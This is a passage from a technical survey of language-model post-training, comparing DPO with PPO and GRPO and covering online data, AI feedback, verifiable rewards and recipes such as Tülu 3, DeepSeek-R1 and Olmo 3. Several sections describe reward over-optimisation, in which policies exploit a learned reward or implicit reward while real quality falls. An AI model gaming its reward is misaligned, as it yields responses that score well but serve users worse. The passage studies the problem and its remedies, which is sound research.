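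Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. After some training, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.79. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55 because B's probability has fallen proportionally far more than A's. But A is now half as likely as it was, and the policy usually gives C, which no one has judged. PPO would have generated C many times during training, and the reward model would have scored it each time.

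Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Under ideal conditions, every policy that PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but DPO has other solutions that PPO cannot reach. In their example, DPO can give a probability of 0.9 to a response that the reference model never produces.

That example is extreme, because real language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero. A milder form of the problem appeared in a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from producing them often.

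The effect can break a model's output altogether. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes training a model that adjusts sound settings through conversation and must reply in a fixed format. With a low β, DPO made the format unreliable on unfamiliar requests. GRPO avoided the problem because every malformed reply the model generated received a reward of −1.

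The probability of preferred responses can fall without anything having gone wrong. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on those same responses, so almost any movement away from that model makes the responses less likely on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), quality first improved as the probability fell, then got worse.

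### DPO against PPO

DPO outperformed PPO in the first tests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People comparing the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

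One result in the DPO paper suggests that its PPO runs were weak. In a task where the model had to write positive film reviews, DPO reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence even when PPO trained on the true reward. Errors in a reward model cannot explain that gap, so PPO must have optimised the reward poorly. Huang and colleagues' careful implementation of PPO later did much better on the Reddit task, although a different judge scored the outputs.

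Xu and colleagues measured how much PPO's settings matter, using programming problems and a 34-billion-parameter model. On the easiest problems, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6% within five attempts. PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A version of DPO that used the model's own programs reached 34.2%, which was far better than PPO with the basic settings but worse than PPO once the advantages were normalised.

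On harder contest problems, PPO solved 22.4% and the fine-tuned model 15.2%. DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code. These tests favour PPO in one respect, because its reward came from running the programs and so avoided the errors of a reward model. On ordinary dialogue, where PPO used a reward model, the difference was smaller. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone on the easiest programming problems, although the paper's abstract claims that PPO beat other methods in all cases.

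Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the most even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same five preference datasets, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. The model averaged 56.8 before this training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023, votes by users of a public website | 54.7 | 55.9 |
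| StackExchange, votes on technical answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, synthetic comparisons | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, synthetic ratings of separate qualities | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO with all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, but changing the data moved the score by more than six points with either method. PPO was better at coding with every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, and it was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. With the best dataset, PPO led by 1.2 points, as large a lead as with any other dataset, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites this study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good.

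For a small team with good comparisons, a gain of about a point may not justify PPO's extra computation and tuning. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method for learning from preferences, because it is simple and efficient. PPO is more attractive when the comparisons cover few of the responses a model might give, or when the model has to find solutions that are not in the data. Liu, Shi and Sun add that a separate reward model can help when comparisons are scarce or when people's choices do not follow the assumed formula.

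### Fresh responses matter more than the loss

DPO differs from PPO in both its loss and its data, so these tests cannot separate the effects of the two. Training is called offline when it uses stored responses and online when it uses responses from the current policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that online methods did clearly better, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data could convincingly explain the gap on its own. Policies trained offline were good at telling which of two responses was better, but worse at writing responses than policies trained online. Larger policies and different losses did not remove the gap.

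In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only how often they updated the model that generated the training data. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been post-trained. For each prompt from real chatbot conversations, the model generated several responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair for DPO. In the offline version, the original model generated all the responses before training began. In the other versions, they replaced the generating model with the newest policy after every one, five or ten updates.

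On AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 27.3% before training to 53.2% with offline DPO. DPO reached 83.1% when the policy wrote new responses after every update and 81.6% when it did so every ten updates, while GRPO reached 75.2%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, offline DPO scored 53.7%, while GRPO and all the versions of DPO with new responses scored between 57.2% and 58.9%.

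The DPO loss is therefore not the main weakness. Xu and colleagues had found something similar for safety. Collecting new responses over a few rounds made DPO's responses safe as often as PPO's, though still less helpful. This also fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that DPO worked better on new summaries ranked by a reward model than on the original human comparisons.

But refreshing the preference pairs brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid. Developers still don't need a value model, and because DPO tolerates slightly outdated responses, many machines can generate text while others update the policy. On mathematics, refreshing the pairs every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update.

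### DPO over-optimises too

Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and its inventors left open whether it could over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Reddit summarisation. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the first pass through the data.

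The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic curve in the same measure of distance fitted them about as well. Larger models over-optimised less. Correcting for the length of the summaries changed the shape of the curve but did not stop the decline.

Across DPO runs, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was a useful guide to summary quality. Developers therefore need to save several versions of the policy during the first pass and judge their responses, as they would with PPO.

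*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the decline to the mismatch between the stored responses and those the current policy generates. It reweights the stored pairs so that they count roughly as if the current policy had generated them. This can help only while the stored responses still resemble the policy's own.

Another remedy is to change the loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so training always pushes, at least slightly, to widen it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (gap − 1)² instead. At a gap of 3, the DPO loss is 0.05 and still pushes the gap wider, while the IPO loss is 4 and pushes it back towards 1. In the tests on summaries, IPO stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less.

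SimPO, another variant, removes the reference model, averages log-probabilities over the length of a response and sets a target for the minimum gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default for teams with moderate computing power. However, without a reference model, the loss does not directly measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

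### Replacing the labellers

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, developers keep the reward model but have a language model make the comparisons. Anthropic's version, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), uses a written list of principles, the constitution, and changes the source of both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

To produce demonstrations, developers give harmful requests to a model that already follows instructions, then prompt it to criticise each answer against one of the principles and rewrite it. They fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. To produce comparisons, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a judge model chooses between them according to a principle. The judge's probabilities can be used as labels. If the judge gives response A 80% and B 20%, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2)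 ≈ 1.39. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

In the original work, AI feedback replaced human judgements of harmlessness, but people still compared responses for helpfulness. People also write the principles, decide which to apply when they conflict, and choose the prompts and the model that judges the responses. That model has usually been trained on human feedback itself.

A model judge is faster than human labellers. A developer who changes a rule can relabel the whole dataset, and the judge can compare the current policy's responses throughout training, which labellers can rarely do. But a single judge makes the same mistakes in every comparison.

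Ivison and colleagues' results show why the use of synthetic preference data spread. When they used DPO to train the same model on each of 14 datasets, the best human dataset gave an average score of 58.1 and the best synthetic one 61.0. How the judgements were made seems to have mattered more than whether people or models made them. Of two datasets from the same project, the one with human preferences scored 56.2 and the one with GPT-4's, which was twice as large, scored 56.9. The strongest datasets for their size had separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, whether from people or models. Some of the benchmarks used a model as the judge, which may have favoured training data that models had labelled.

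Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever response they like, without a standard to follow. In the same tests, training on their votes improved instruction following but reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data.

AI feedback is now common in open recipes. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI had a language model rate most of the responses it used to build preference pairs. For the later Olmo 3 models, it built pairs by labelling a strong model's response as preferred and a much weaker model's as rejected, so most pairs needed no individual judgement. Human comparisons are still better when a developer wants to know what its own users prefer, or when nobody has shown that the AI judge can recognise a good answer.

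### Replacing the reward model with a check

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct, and the result can serve as the reward. Tülu 3's developers named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no reward model or comparisons to train one, but it does require problems with known answers or tests.

Checking answers requires care. Lanchantin and colleagues used software that recognises different forms of the same answer, such as 2/4 and 0.5. They dropped problems that ask for a proof, because comparing final answers cannot verify one, and multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answer without useful reasoning. They also removed synthetic problems, whose reference answers might be wrong, leaving about 261,000 problems. For programming, Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise.

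With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns from a problem only if some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts per problem, this happens 99% of the time if the model's success rate is 50%, 34% of the time if it is 5%, and less than 1% of the time if it is 0.1%. DPO has the same limitation, since it needs a correct and an incorrect response to form a pair. Developers therefore choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

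A check can be wrong or incomplete, like the two simple tests Wen and colleagues used for each program, but it does not become less reliable just because the policy writes in an unfamiliar style. Developers can therefore train for longer than they safely could against a learned reward.

For most requests, a program cannot check whether the response is good. It can confirm that a poem has 14 lines, but not that it is moving. The right tone for a reply to a grieving user depends on what people value. A program could compare a model's decision to refuse or answer with a stored label, but someone must first decide which requests to refuse. These cases still need a reward model, a judge with written criteria, or people.

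Developers can use both kinds of reward in one run. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with chat prompts in the same batches, scoring the mathematics answers with a check and the chat responses with a reward model. This gave better average results than training on either kind of prompt alone, and it improved chat responses more than training only on chat prompts did.

A third source of reward is a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response, and a teacher model gives probabilities for each token. Shen and colleagues explain that the original method replaced the reward with a measure of how much the two models differ, while newer hybrids add the teacher's signal to GRPO. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one number at the end, which helps with long responses. But the method requires a good existing teacher, and the student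 can pick up its faults.

### Starting without supervised fine-tuning

Chu and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning to work directly on a base model, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, succeeded with a much larger one. The company's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1.

R1-Zero was trained with GRPO directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The prompt was a short template with instructions to write out the reasoning and then the answer. The model received rewards for correct final answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and for following this format. During training, its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches. Its results on competition mathematics improved greatly, although nobody had shown it examples of this kind of reasoning.

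The outputs were hard to read, and the model often mixed languages in a single response. The reward covered only the answer and the format, so a clear explanation scored no higher than a confusing one. The training also did little to improve the model at tasks such as writing or open conversation.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long, readable solutions. It then ran reinforcement learning again with an added reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance on the reasoning problems. Next, it collected correct and readable responses from that model, added examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning checked answers to reasoning problems and used reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness. Fine-tuning gave the model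 a readable style and wider abilities, while the reward models made it possible to score responses to requests that have no correct answer.

Cai writes that skipping supervised fine-tuning has a negligible effect on the final performance of reasoning models, but offers no experiments to support this. The claim is reasonable if performance means correct answers from a strong base model. DeepSeek's decision to restore the stage shows that the claim does not hold for a general assistant. Skipping the stage makes most sense for research on what reinforcement learning can teach by itself, or for a narrow task where only the answer matters.

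DeepSeek also tried dropping the later stages. It fine-tuned smaller models on R1's responses, without reinforcement learning, and found that this worked better than applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a small model. For a team with a small model and access to a strong model's responses, supervised fine-tuning may be the most useful stage to keep.

### How published recipes combine the stages

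The table compares InstructGPT with three later recipes. The Olmo 3 entry is for the version that writes out its reasoning.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training | SFT, reward model, PPO | SFT, DPO, PPO | SFT, GRPO, SFT, GRPO | SFT, DPO, a variant of GRPO |
| Source of demonstrations | Labellers | People and models | Mostly models, with human editing and selection | Mostly models |
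| Source of preferences | Labellers' rankings | Mostly a model's ratings | Reward models in the last stage | Strong and weak models' responses |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Reward model | Automatic checks | Checks first, then checks and reward models | Checks and a model judge |

All four start with supervised fine-tuning and end with reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use DPO in between to learn general preferences, which takes less compute than the later training on checkable tasks. Models have taken over most of the labellers' original role by writing the demonstrations and making or replacing the comparisons. People still choose the prompts, the judges and the criteria.

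The recipes do not show that any particular order is best. Their developers used different base models, data and amounts of computation, and each changed several stages at once.

Much less is known about closed models. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI described fine-tuning on responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. It did not disclose the algorithm, the weight of each reward or the amount of human data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leading companies use DPO at all, how many comparisons still come from people, or how often the companies repeat the stages.
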